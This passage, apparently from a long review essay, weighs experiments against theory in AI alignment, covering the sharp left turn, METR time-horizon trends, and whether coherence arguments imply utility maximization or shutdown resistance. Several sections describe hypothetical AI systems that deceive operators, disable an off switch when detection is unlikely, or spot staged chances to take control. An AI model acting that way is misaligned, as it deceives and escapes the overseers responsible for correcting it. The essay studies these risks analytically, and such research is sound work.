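One argument for starting from experiments comes from the history of science. For most of the history of medicine, and in chemistry before the 17th century, people had no reliable way to collect evidence about their main questions. Rival schools formed around founders, whose followers filled in details and argued with the other schools. The work probably felt lively to the people doing it, but without new observations they had no way to show that a school was wrong, and the same disputes went on for generations.

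Practice has also tended to come before theory, as it did with steam engines. Einstein's general relativity is the usual counterexample, and people remember it partly because such cases are rare.

This history is a better argument against pure theory than for relying on practice. A theory of steam engines came a century after the first engines, and a similar delay with superintelligence could be fatal. Mathematics is also a large exception, since mathematicians have made steady progress without experiments.

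Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, allows for that exception. In his slides for the talk *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), he wrote that a science generally needs either empirical data or a clear mathematical theory, because researchers need something outside themselves "that can tell you when you're wrong". He thought alignment had lacked both until very recently. Logical induction meets his standard because other mathematicians can check the proofs, but an argument about what a superintelligence would want usually doesn't meet it.

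Errors also build up in long arguments, as with the six premises that each had a probability of 0.8 but all held with a probability of only 0.26. Suppose that a researcher can test each step before taking the next, and that the tests catch nine out of ten mistakes in time to fix them. Each step is then right with probability 0.98, and the whole argument with probability

0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89

Even someone who never made a mistake would have too many arguments to search through. If every step allows ten valid inferences, there are 10²⁰ arguments of twenty steps, and hardly any reach an interesting conclusion. Natural selection follows from a few facts that farmers had known for thousands of years: offspring resemble their parents, some animals leave more offspring than others, and the difference depends partly on inherited traits. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace were the first to develop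 this into a full theory, in the 19th century, after years of collecting specimens. Their theory was still a short argument from general premises, and it was right. So the example shows that good arguments of this kind are hard to find, but it gives no reason to distrust one once it is found.

### Experiments that both sides accept

Experiments can also help people who disagree. According to *More Is Different for AI*, people firmly in the engineering camp tend to see the philosophical camp as confused, while people firmly in the philosophical camp tend to see most engineering work as beside the point. Neither side can persuade the other with arguments whose premises the other side rejects, but they might still agree in advance on what an experiment would show.

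McGrath proposes that people with opposing expectations design a study together to test whether current language models would meaningfully help a bioterrorist. He wants this adversarial collaboration to settle the question for current models and to show whether such collaborations can produce evaluations that people trust.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak assumes that the first AIs to match human abilities will largely be scaled-up versions of current models, in which case what researchers learn now should apply to them. He also doubts that a safety method will work on future systems if it shows no sign of working on current ones. That would count against most of agent foundations, but only if his assumption about scaling is right.

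Barak doesn't expect experience alone to make AI safe. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but the death rate per kilometer took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100. He thinks AI is moving far too fast for such gradual improvement, and he points out that an AI can go wrong in many more ways than a flight can.

In his blog post *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson calls Yudkowsky and MIRI "Orthodox" and people like himself "Reform", after two branches of Judaism. Reform researchers, he writes, see work on existing systems as one of the only ways to get feedback from the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, defending the Orthodox side in the comments, agreed that people have "a terrible track record of solving problems without feedback from reality" and said the difficulty of getting that feedback was a main reason for Orthodox pessimism. But he asked how studying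 the failures of DALL-E, an image generator, would show which methods could align an agent that might be deceiving its developers.

So both sides accept much of the historical argument. They disagree about whether experiments on current systems provide the kind of feedback that matters.

### Grey goo

The engineer K. Eric Drexler raised an alarm about nanotechnology by reasoning, and later revised it. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If one such machine and each of its copies made a new copy every 1,000 seconds, there would be 2³⁶ of them, or about 69 billion, after ten hours. Drexler warned that machines able to feed on natural materials could destroy life on Earth, a scenario that became known as grey goo.

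By 2004, Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix had concluded that manufacturers wouldn't need free-roaming replicators. A fixed factory could make the same products with machinery that can't move around or live off natural materials. They thought someone might still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, but that this would be very difficult, and they worried more about other weapons.

This story reflects well on Drexler, though people often tell it to make fun of pessimists. He noticed a possible danger, warned others, kept working on the question and changed his mind. The empiricist complaint applies to people who give a warning but don't keep working on the question.

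The story supports experiments less than it first appears to, because nobody had built a replicator and watched what it did. Drexler and Phoenix revised the forecast mainly by thinking about a better design, and they didn't refute the basic mechanism. Michael Nielsen (2024), a scientist who has written about the risks of new technology, points out that people ridicule grey goo even though something like it has happened at least twice on Earth. The original argument was about what a self-replicating machine could do, so it couldn't establish that engineers would want to build one. Arguments about expected utility maximizers have the same gap.

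### The sharp left turn

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) contains a more detailed version of Kokotajlo's question. Soares predicts that some AI will eventually perform well enough outside the situations its training covered, even far outside them, to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the sharp left turn. He expects the AI's abilities to carry over to the new situations but its good behavior to break down.

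Soares thinks an AI's abilities generalize differently from its goals. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, because those lessons have a simple logical structure, as arithmetic does. A system that has learned some of them is therefore likely to learn more. Nothing similar moves its goals toward what the developers want, because accurate thinking is useful for any goal. An AI that plans better also has more reason to get around its training, since accepting shutdown interferes with most goals.

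He imagines a company called OpenMind that tests its AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs pursue whatever objective the operators describe in English, let certain characters remove them from the game, don't strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*, and answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then one AI takes the sharp left turn. It still accurately judges how likely bad outcomes are, as OpenMind trained it to, but it begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators when that helps.

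Soares's main precedent is again human evolution. Humans became able to reason about reproductive success, but they didn't start eating for its sake. They also broke long-standing trends by building machines that fly far faster and higher than any bird. They did this without redesigning their own brains, so Soares doesn't think the turn requires an AI that improves itself.

He admits that, inconveniently for this theory, skeptics will probably remain skeptical until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expected is already in. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could an AI that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, although he can't specify those levels in advance.

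Bayes' rule shows when a reassuring test result should count for nothing:

odds of a sharp left turn, after the test = odds before × P(result, if one is coming) / P(result, if none is coming)

If OpenMind's AIs would pass the tests in either case, the two probabilities are equal and the odds don't change. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a polite chatbot proves that alignment is easy.

But some test results are probably more likely if Soares's theory is true than if it is false. Suppose researchers gave a model steadily less familiar tasks, and it kept its skills but stopped following instructions. That would be evidence for the theory, so it must be at least some evidence against the theory if the model keeps following instructions. That evidence could be weak, particularly if the model can tell it is being tested.

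### The first critical attempt

Engineers normally survive unpleasant surprises and learn from them. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers can do this with weak systems, but at some point they will run a system that could kill everyone if it is misaligned, and their methods have to work on that first critical attempt. Soares concludes that people probably need to master the science of general intelligence before they have spent much time working with it.

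This is a practical version of the problem of induction. Past cases support a prediction only if the next case resembles them in the ways that matter. If a method has passed n tests without a failure, and nothing was known about its failure rate beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that it fails the next test at 1/(n + 2). After 998 tests, that is 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose there is a probability q that the critical system differs from the tested ones in a way that makes the tests irrelevant, and that in this case the method fails with probability f. The total risk is

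risk = (1 − q) / (n + 2) + q × f

If q is 0.2 and f is 0.5, the risk after 998 tests is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.101. After a million tests it is still about 0.100, so more tests of the same kind hardly help. Researchers have to reduce q, for example by checking whether their findings held up when AI systems changed in the past, or reduce f by finding methods that tolerate such changes.

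Theory has the same weakness, because a theorem about ideal agents is useful only if the critical system resembles one.

At least one difference between the tests and the critical attempt is hard to remove. A sufficiently powerful AI would have a real opportunity to take control, which the weaker AIs in the tests never had. Researchers can stage such an opportunity, but a capable AI may recognize that it is fake.

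### What experimenters concede

McGrath accepts that experiments will look like a waste of time to anyone who believes that there will be a sharp discontinuity and that all the important risks come after it. He would respond by looking for something similar in current systems. Researchers can study sudden changes in existing networks and investigate how physically plausible an extremely fast takeoff is. They can also train small models to deceive people or pursue the wrong goal, and study the failure while it is harmless.

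He credits the rationalist style with raising the possibility of a discontinuity at all, and thinks it may produce completely new approaches. He even wonders whether he prefers experiments because he lacks imagination.

McGrath would favor putting more effort into theory if dangerous systems were close and nobody knew how to solve the known problems. That condition is closer to being met in late 2026 than it was when he wrote. But theory is slow, so a short deadline also makes it less likely to help in time. Altair thinks agent foundations may need a few more years, which could be too long.

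Steinhardt makes a larger concession. He argues that anyone who takes past trends seriously has to expect surprises, because AI systems have repeatedly changed in kind as they grew. Cheap storage made it practical for machines to learn from data in the 1990s. Faster chips later made deep networks better than simpler methods, and the largest language models could then learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, though nobody had trained them to do so. The record of past trends is therefore partly a reason not to rely on extrapolating them.

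In an appendix to the series, he calls it "pretty sketchy" to extrapolate from only four examples. He looks at other sciences and finds that such changes are common there too, especially in biology. In physics, for example, a lump of uranium starts a nuclear reaction only when there is enough of it, packed densely enough.

Steinhardt therefore wants forecasters to use thought experiments alongside what they know about humans and current AI. *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* applies this approach to deceptive alignment. He is usually skeptical of such stories at first, but becomes less so when he remembers how often larger systems have surprised people.

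He still thinks findings often survive these changes. In 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a network give a badly wrong answer. The problem has persisted even though networks have changed a great deal since then. In biology, a group of researchers studied viruses that infect bacteria because these were the simplest living system available, and much of what they learned turned out to apply to humans.

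One weakness of the comparison with biology is that biologists who studied simple organisms already knew a lot about the complicated ones they hoped to explain. Without that knowledge, someone who had studied only bacteria might conclude that people also reproduce by splitting in two.

Steinhardt also expects a network in an unfamiliar situation to extend what it learned in one of a few natural ways. These could include both "do what people want" and "fool people", but because there are only a few, relatively little extra information might be enough to select the right one. This is more hopeful than Soares's picture, but it still faces the SmartVault problem, where training data could not distinguish an honest reporter from one that says what people would believe. Steinhardt agrees that checking a network's outputs may not supply the missing information, and hopes that better tools for inspecting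 networks will.

### Whether progress has been continuous

Evidence about sudden new abilities depends heavily on what researchers measure. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* explains that a model's skill at predicting the next word improves fairly predictably as it grows, while specific abilities can appear abruptly. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

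Some of these jumps may come from the choice of measure. *Sharp Left Turn*, a research summary, cites a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues that makes this argument. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model must get all of them right to score, and its errors are independent:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
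| 99% | 82% |

Accuracy on each step rises gradually, but a test that scores only the finished task shows almost no progress and then a rapid climb. Developers who measured the individual steps would anticipate the ability, but they would need to know which steps to measure. The jump is also still real for anyone who cares only whether the AI can do the whole task.

Other jumps are harder to explain this way. In 2021, researchers trained small networks on simple mathematical problems. After 1,000 training steps, the networks had perfect accuracy on the problems they were trained on but did very poorly on new ones. Their accuracy on new problems rose suddenly at around 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million. The networks were tiny and the tasks artificial, but the change was in how the networks generalized, which is what Soares's argument is about.

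The best-known measure of overall progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon used to double about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The growth over a year is then

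2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times at the old rate

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 times at the new rate

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reported the faster pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

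The trend has become much steeper, but it shows no single jump between successive models that would separate safe systems from dangerous ones. This is moderate evidence that progress is continuous in software tasks, and weaker evidence that it is continuous in other work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations AI models designed for them to be useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

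Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic problem. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI ability has units like that. Scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. A small gain in test score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, so a smooth curve of scores doesn't prove that ability changed smoothly.

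A continuous change can also be too fast for experiments to keep up. During a six-month safety study, the time horizon of the best models would grow by a factor of 1.8 at the old rate and 3.2 at the new one.

The pace may increase further as AI does more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

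Two recent forecasts do not require a sudden jump in AI progress. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers could run short of computing power for experiments.

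### Why smooth progress does not settle what a model wants

Time horizons measure what a model can do when it tries, not what it would choose to do if nobody could stop it. Two models could complete the same tasks, one because it accepts correction and the other because it expects people to catch it if it misbehaves.

Behavior can also change suddenly while ability improves smoothly and the goal stays the same. The agent with the off switch left the switch alone when it had a 25% chance of being caught disabling it, but disabled it when the chance was 10%. Its skill at avoiding detection could improve gradually, but it would start disabling the switch as soon as the chance of being caught fell below 20%.

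Real models are less exact than this. Some would probably try too early and fail, which would give developers the kind of warning that Kulveit expects from continuous progress. But developers would get that warning by watching for tampering, not from a graph of the models' abilities.

Migliarini and colleagues also found wide differences between models that general ability didn't explain, which is some evidence that motives don't simply follow ability.

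Continuity could still help if developers correct each generation of models before building the next. In a discussion under *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, one optimist argues that developers can learn from each generation and add what was missing to the training data or the written rules for the model's behavior. The reply, which its writer admits is uncharitable, is that this amounts to expecting no sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet. That is unfair because the optimist also describes a way to find and fix problems, but it works only on problems that show up before they become catastrophic.

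The review also presents the claim that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities, which is the opposite of Soares's. One reason is that judging whether an outcome is good is often easier than bringing it about, so a model might understand what people want in situations where it can't yet do much. But understanding what people want is different from wanting it, and Soares expects a superintelligence to understand human wishes perfectly well. The review traces part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side assumes. If people keep checking an AI's work, they can correct its behavior as its abilities grow, but an AI that learns and acts on its own for long periods gets much less correction.

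The optimist made an exception for AI that improves itself, especially without a human involved, and wished someone would ban it. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI already does enough of the research there to speed up progress substantially, which brings developers closer to the case the optimist excluded.

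## Whether capable agents must maximize a utility function

Tests on current models can't show what a far more capable system will want. A theorem about every capable agent could help, and for years many people in AI safety believed they had one. They needed it because the off-switch calculation assumed an agent that maximizes expected utility, and gradient descent doesn't write a utility function into a network's weights.

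The coherence argument would supply the missing step. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets it out in roughly this form before attacking it:

1. An agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act like an expected utility maximizer.

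A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The conclusion that an AI maximizes expected utility requires only that some set of probabilities and utilities would lead to the same choices, even if the AI doesn't calculate expected utilities.

Omohundro relied on an argument of this kind in 2007. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), whose conclusion is more cautious than the numbered one. Yudkowsky offers expected utility as a provisional answer to the question of how an advanced AI would look to people, "by default and barring special cases".

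### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C and a dollar. A trader gives it B in exchange for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent, then C for A and a cent. The agent has C again, and 97 cents. After 33 such rounds it has C and one cent. It preferred the new item at every swap, but it would have been better off refusing every trade.

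This is a money pump. No utility function fits these preferences, because the numbers would have to satisfy

U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)

Any of the six ways to rank the three options would protect the agent, so the argument doesn't show which option the agent should like best.

Yudkowsky applies the same idea to trade-offs. In his example, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant would save one child for $1,000,000, and a dialysis machine would save three people for $100,000. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, reversing both decisions would save two more lives for $900,000 less. To avoid all such mistakes, the administrator must spend roughly as if each life had the same price, even if naming a price seems offensive.

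His example with uncertainty comes from an experiment known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million)

and the second requires

0.45 × U($5 million) > 0.5 × U($1 million)

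Doubling both sides of the second line gives the opposite of the first, so nobody with both preferences is maximizing expected utility.

To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch set to A before a coin toss. Heads gives the player nothing. Tails gives a certain $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a cent to move the switch to B. When the coin lands tails, A becomes a certain $1 million, so the player pays another cent to move the switch back.

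### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem that people most often cite in this debate comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among options, including gambles, and has four axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent |
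| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

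The proof uses gambles to measure utility. The delivery robot assigned a utility of 10 to an on-time parcel, 4 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. The 4 means the robot is indifferent between a parcel that is certainly late and a gamble with a 40% chance of being on time and a 60% chance of being lost. The proof needs continuity because otherwise there might be no such gamble, and it needs independence because otherwise the late parcel's utility might change with the other possible outcomes.

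The theorem shows what follows from the axioms and doesn't involve losing money. Anyone who wants to apply it to AI needs a separate reason to think that AI will satisfy the axioms. Money pumps are supposed to be that reason, with the cycle supporting transitivity and the switch supporting independence.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his demonstrations aren't proofs. For the real argument, he points to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. A policy is a rule for acting on observations. Roughly, another policy dominates an agent's policy unless the agent's policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all possible circumstances. That is close to the first premise. But Thornley points out that the theorem assumes the agent already has complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an AI will have them.

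### Whether the conclusion predicts anything

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that even if the argument works, its conclusion excludes no behavior, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a harmless creature that lies on the ground and twitches is a perfect expected utility maximizer if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact twitch it makes after each possible history of the world and 0 to everything else.

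The same reasoning can justify the trades of the agent in the money pump. Perhaps it wanted B on Monday, A on Tuesday and C on Wednesday, and thought the changes were worth three cents. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started, but they got a trip for their money.

This is a serious problem for anyone who argues that an agent will be dangerous because it is coherent. The agent that disabled its off switch did so because its utility depended only on whether it completed the task. An agent could satisfy all four axioms and still give its highest utility to histories in which it leaves the switch alone.

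One answer is that training would remove such odd preferences, because reinforcement learning usually rewards results and a system that wastes effort going in circles gets worse results. This is reasonable, and Shah himself thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI. But the argument is about how developers train AI and doesn't depend on any theorem about utility.

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of agents, thinks the theorems show that if an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to describe it. She agrees that they can't show that an agent is goal-directed, and thinks the field needs better assumptions for studying goals. Shah similarly says the theorems describe how an agent with goals should think. On this reading, the theorems are useful for designing or analyzing an agent, but they can't provide the support that the a priori case for danger needs.

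A LessWrong post, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses a connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Grace (2021) tries to supply that connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from her research group, AI Impacts, accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness. Grace replies that the relevant question is whether coherence makes some behavior more probable.

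She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it really has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. If the assistant really wants the user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it decides, even though an observer could say it wanted exactly this sequence of choices.

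Grace thinks such pressure could act in three ways: an agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent rivals may beat it. She guesses that the result will usually resemble the original agent with less internal conflict. An agent that is at first indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on valuing the red ball at exactly twelve blue ones. It probably wouldn't develop a taste for one particular sequence of trades. The more coherent agent would also waste less, and so pursue its goals more effectively.

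This is a good reply to the claim that we can learn nothing from coherence, but the pressure could be weak. Grace notes that humans are still inconsistent about the Allais gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. She also says the argument may not apply to a system that has only behavioral tendencies and nothing inside it like a preference. A theorem also can't establish whether a trained network has preferences in her sense.

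### Gaps in preferences

Thornley disputes the first premise instead. He reviewed the theorems that people had called coherence theorems and found none showing that an agent must act like an expected utility maximizer or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. His main target is completeness, the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. This assumption is not trivial, though it can seem so because an agent always has to choose something.

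An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone choosing between two identical pots of $10 is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either pot would make them prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not make them prefer it. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

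Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A, but it has a gap between B and each of the other two. A trader can try to exploit this:

- The agent has A+, and the trader offers B. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
- The trader then offers A for B. The agent again has no preference, so it may accept.

If the agent accepts both times, its strategy is dominated, because it ends up with only the egg when it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

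However, the agent's preferences don't force it to accept both trades. Thornley suggests a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it took B, and A is worse than A+, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. It doesn't prefer A to B, so following the rule leaves it no worse off by its own standards.

He also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw being left with two worse options would not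 have turned down X.

Not every such rule works as well. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for things it strictly prefers to what it has. That blocks the trader above, but it can also make the agent miss out on gains. Suppose the agent starts with A and can swap it for B, then B for A+. It refuses the first trade because it doesn't strictly prefer B to A, so it keeps A and misses the extra dollar that comes with A+.

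In reply, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book gives money pumps for all four axioms, assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, so having turned down A+ can't make A a bad choice now. Even if that principle of rationality is correct, a forecast about AI depends on whether advanced AI will in fact ignore the options it turned down. Thornley sees no reason to expect that it will, since an AI that remembers those options can avoid the loss. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with gaps in its preferences either.

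Memory can also protect an agent that violates independence. The player with the switch could pay one cent to move it to B and then stick to the plan after the coin lands tails. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in 1990. It is harder to defend than Thornley's rule because, after the toss, the player must act against a preference for the certain million.

### Replies to Thornley

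Some readers complained that the title *There are no coherence theorems* was false. One commenter said the theorems are real and obviously relevant to coherence, and compared the title to denying that voting theory has impossibility theorems because people can question their assumptions. Thornley answered that he was following earlier writers, who used "coherence theorem" for a result that links departures from expected utility to dominated strategies. On a looser definition there are plenty of coherence theorems, but the first premise is still unproved. The complaint seems fair as a point about words, but it doesn't answer his objection to the argument.

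Yudkowsky replied that a trader could swap any two goods between which the agent has no preference, in whichever direction completes the money pump, without the agent objecting. Thornley's rule answers this directly, because an agent that follows it objects to the second swap.

A better objection is that the gaps in the agent's preferences may stop showing in its behavior as it makes more choices. Once the agent has given up A+ for B, it will refuse A from then on, just as if it preferred B to A. Each choice can settle another comparison in this way. After enough choices, the agent may behave as though it had picked a utility function at random and then maximized it.

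This narrows but doesn't remove the practical difference between Thornley's agent and an ordinary maximizer. A maximizer with a fixed utility function for eggs and albums will make the same choice whenever it starts afresh, unless it is exactly indifferent. An agent with a gap in its preferences might choose the egg one day and the album the next, and adding a dollar to one option wouldn't settle the choice. This difference could matter a great deal if the gap is between being switched off and continuing to run.

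### Whether advanced AI would avoid every loss

The second premise, that advanced AI won't pursue dominated strategies, is also open to doubt. The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that AI may not become immune to exploitation in the sense the argument requires, because the drawbacks of complete immunity may outweigh its benefits.

A money pump harms an agent only if a trader runs it, and the trader needs to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to offer. There are also many easier ways to take advantage of an agent, such as fraud, threats and better knowledge of the stock market, and these work even against a perfect expected utility maximizer.

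Immunity also has drawbacks. Finding the choice with the highest expected utility can take an impractical amount of computing when the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. Developers could instead use the same effort to make the AI better at something else, such as judging investments.

Bales points out that successful organizations live with this kind of inconsistency. Suppose three members of a company's board vote on plans X, Y and Z:

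| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a three-member board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. By majority vote, the board has the same circular preferences as the agent that lost 99 cents. Boards still vote by majority, presumably because rivals rarely exploit the cycle or because voting has other advantages. The comparison is only suggestive, since a superintelligence might face cleverer opponents than a board does and find consistency easier to achieve.

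Continuity is a problem for the first premise too. Bales finds no money pump that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a cent to avoid some terrible outcome, however unlikely. An AI that gave infinite weight to some kinds of suffering might behave this way, and it isn't obvious that anyone could profit from it.

Bales allows that expected utility may still be useful for thinking about AI. He thinks pressure to perform well may push AI closer to expected utility maximization, particularly in situations that it often encounters or in which someone is likely to exploit it. Grace holds a similar view. Bales also suspects that the money pump argument for completeness may succeed after all if the aim is only to model an AI's behavior. But he agrees with Shah that the model yields no predictions without assumptions about what the AI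 values, which have to come from outside the model.

### Building agents with gaps

Critics asked Thornley for a concrete example of a capable, useful system with incomplete preferences. Several researchers have since tried to build one or to work out what that would require, mostly because such a system might not resist shutdown.

The theory has some unwelcome consequences. A common way to describe incomplete preferences uses several utility functions at once, and the agent prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher on all of them. Suppose there are two functions. One option gives 1 on both for certain. The other is a coin toss that gives 3 on the first and 0 on the second, or the reverse. Its expected utility on each is

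0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5

The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to the certain option. But it doesn't prefer either possible result of the toss to the certain option, because each result is worse on one of the functions.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) treats this as a reason to give up the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) combines the same kind of oddity with one further principle to argue against some forms of incompleteness. This argument doesn't depend on money pumps, so Thornley's rule doesn't answer it. But it concerns what is rational or valuable, and an AI could have preferences that are odd in this way without losing anything. The 2024 paper also gives a reason to keep incompleteness. Under fairly weak assumptions, any ranking of infinite outcomes is either incomplete or has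 no finite description.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game in which an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences without fully knowing them. Every action has two parts, a task and an instruction about whether to shut down. The AI must shut down when told to, must neither block nor cause the instruction, and must otherwise do its task well. Its preferences about tasks and its preferences about shutdown must also not depend on each other. "Non-Archimedean" utilities let one consideration outrank another regardless of the amounts involved, which violates the continuity axiom. On this account, safety could require an AI to violate two of the four axioms.

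Researchers have also trained small agents with this kind of gap in their preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who want an agent to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent would prefer finishing its task to failing it in the same amount of time, but would have no preference between a long run and one cut short by shutdown. It would therefore lack the usual reason to disable its off switch.

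Cullen and colleagues used gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares, collects coins, and can press buttons that make the game last longer. An agent rewarded only for coins would learn to press a button whenever doing so would earn it more coins. Cullen and colleagues instead reduced the reward when the agent kept producing games of the same length. They then measured whether the agent made each length equally likely, and how many coins it collected compared with the highest expected total for a game of that length.

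The trained agents came close to the maximum score on both. If an agent still chooses the shorter and longer games equally often when the longer one offers more coins, it passes Thornley's test for a gap, because the extra coins don't make it favor the longer game.

This is an example of what the critics asked for, except that it isn't powerful. A gridworld agent can't persuade its operators or change its own code, and no one has shown that the gap would persist in a system that could. Shah's point also applies here, since some utility function over whole histories fits these agents perfectly. Their promise for safety therefore lies in how they treat longer and shorter games.

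### What follows for a trained system

Coherence supports some predictions about a trained AI. Suppose developers train a delivery robot with a reward for saving time and a penalty for using fuel. On one street it burns three liters to save ten minutes, and on another it passes up a chance to save ten minutes by burning one liter. If it reversed both decisions, it would save the same amount of time and use two liters less. Training penalizes that waste, so after enough training the robot will probably trade fuel for time at a roughly consistent rate, at least on streets like the ones it trained on.

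That price doesn't show how the robot will treat its off switch. One robot might want its parcels delivered whatever happens to it, and another might have a preference gap between running and being off, yet both could make the same choices on every street. To predict that the robot will disable its switch, a forecaster needs evidence from its training or from tests that its preferences extend to shutdown.

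The failure of the coherence argument doesn't make the robot safe. Developers increasingly reward AI for results on long tasks, which could produce goal-directed systems even if no theorem requires it, and an agent with incomplete preferences could still do great harm. But coherence gives developers no reason to rule out in advance an AI whose preferences have a gap about shutdown. To build one, they would need a training method that creates the gap and maintains it as the AI becomes more capable.

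## Whether most possible goals lead to seeking power

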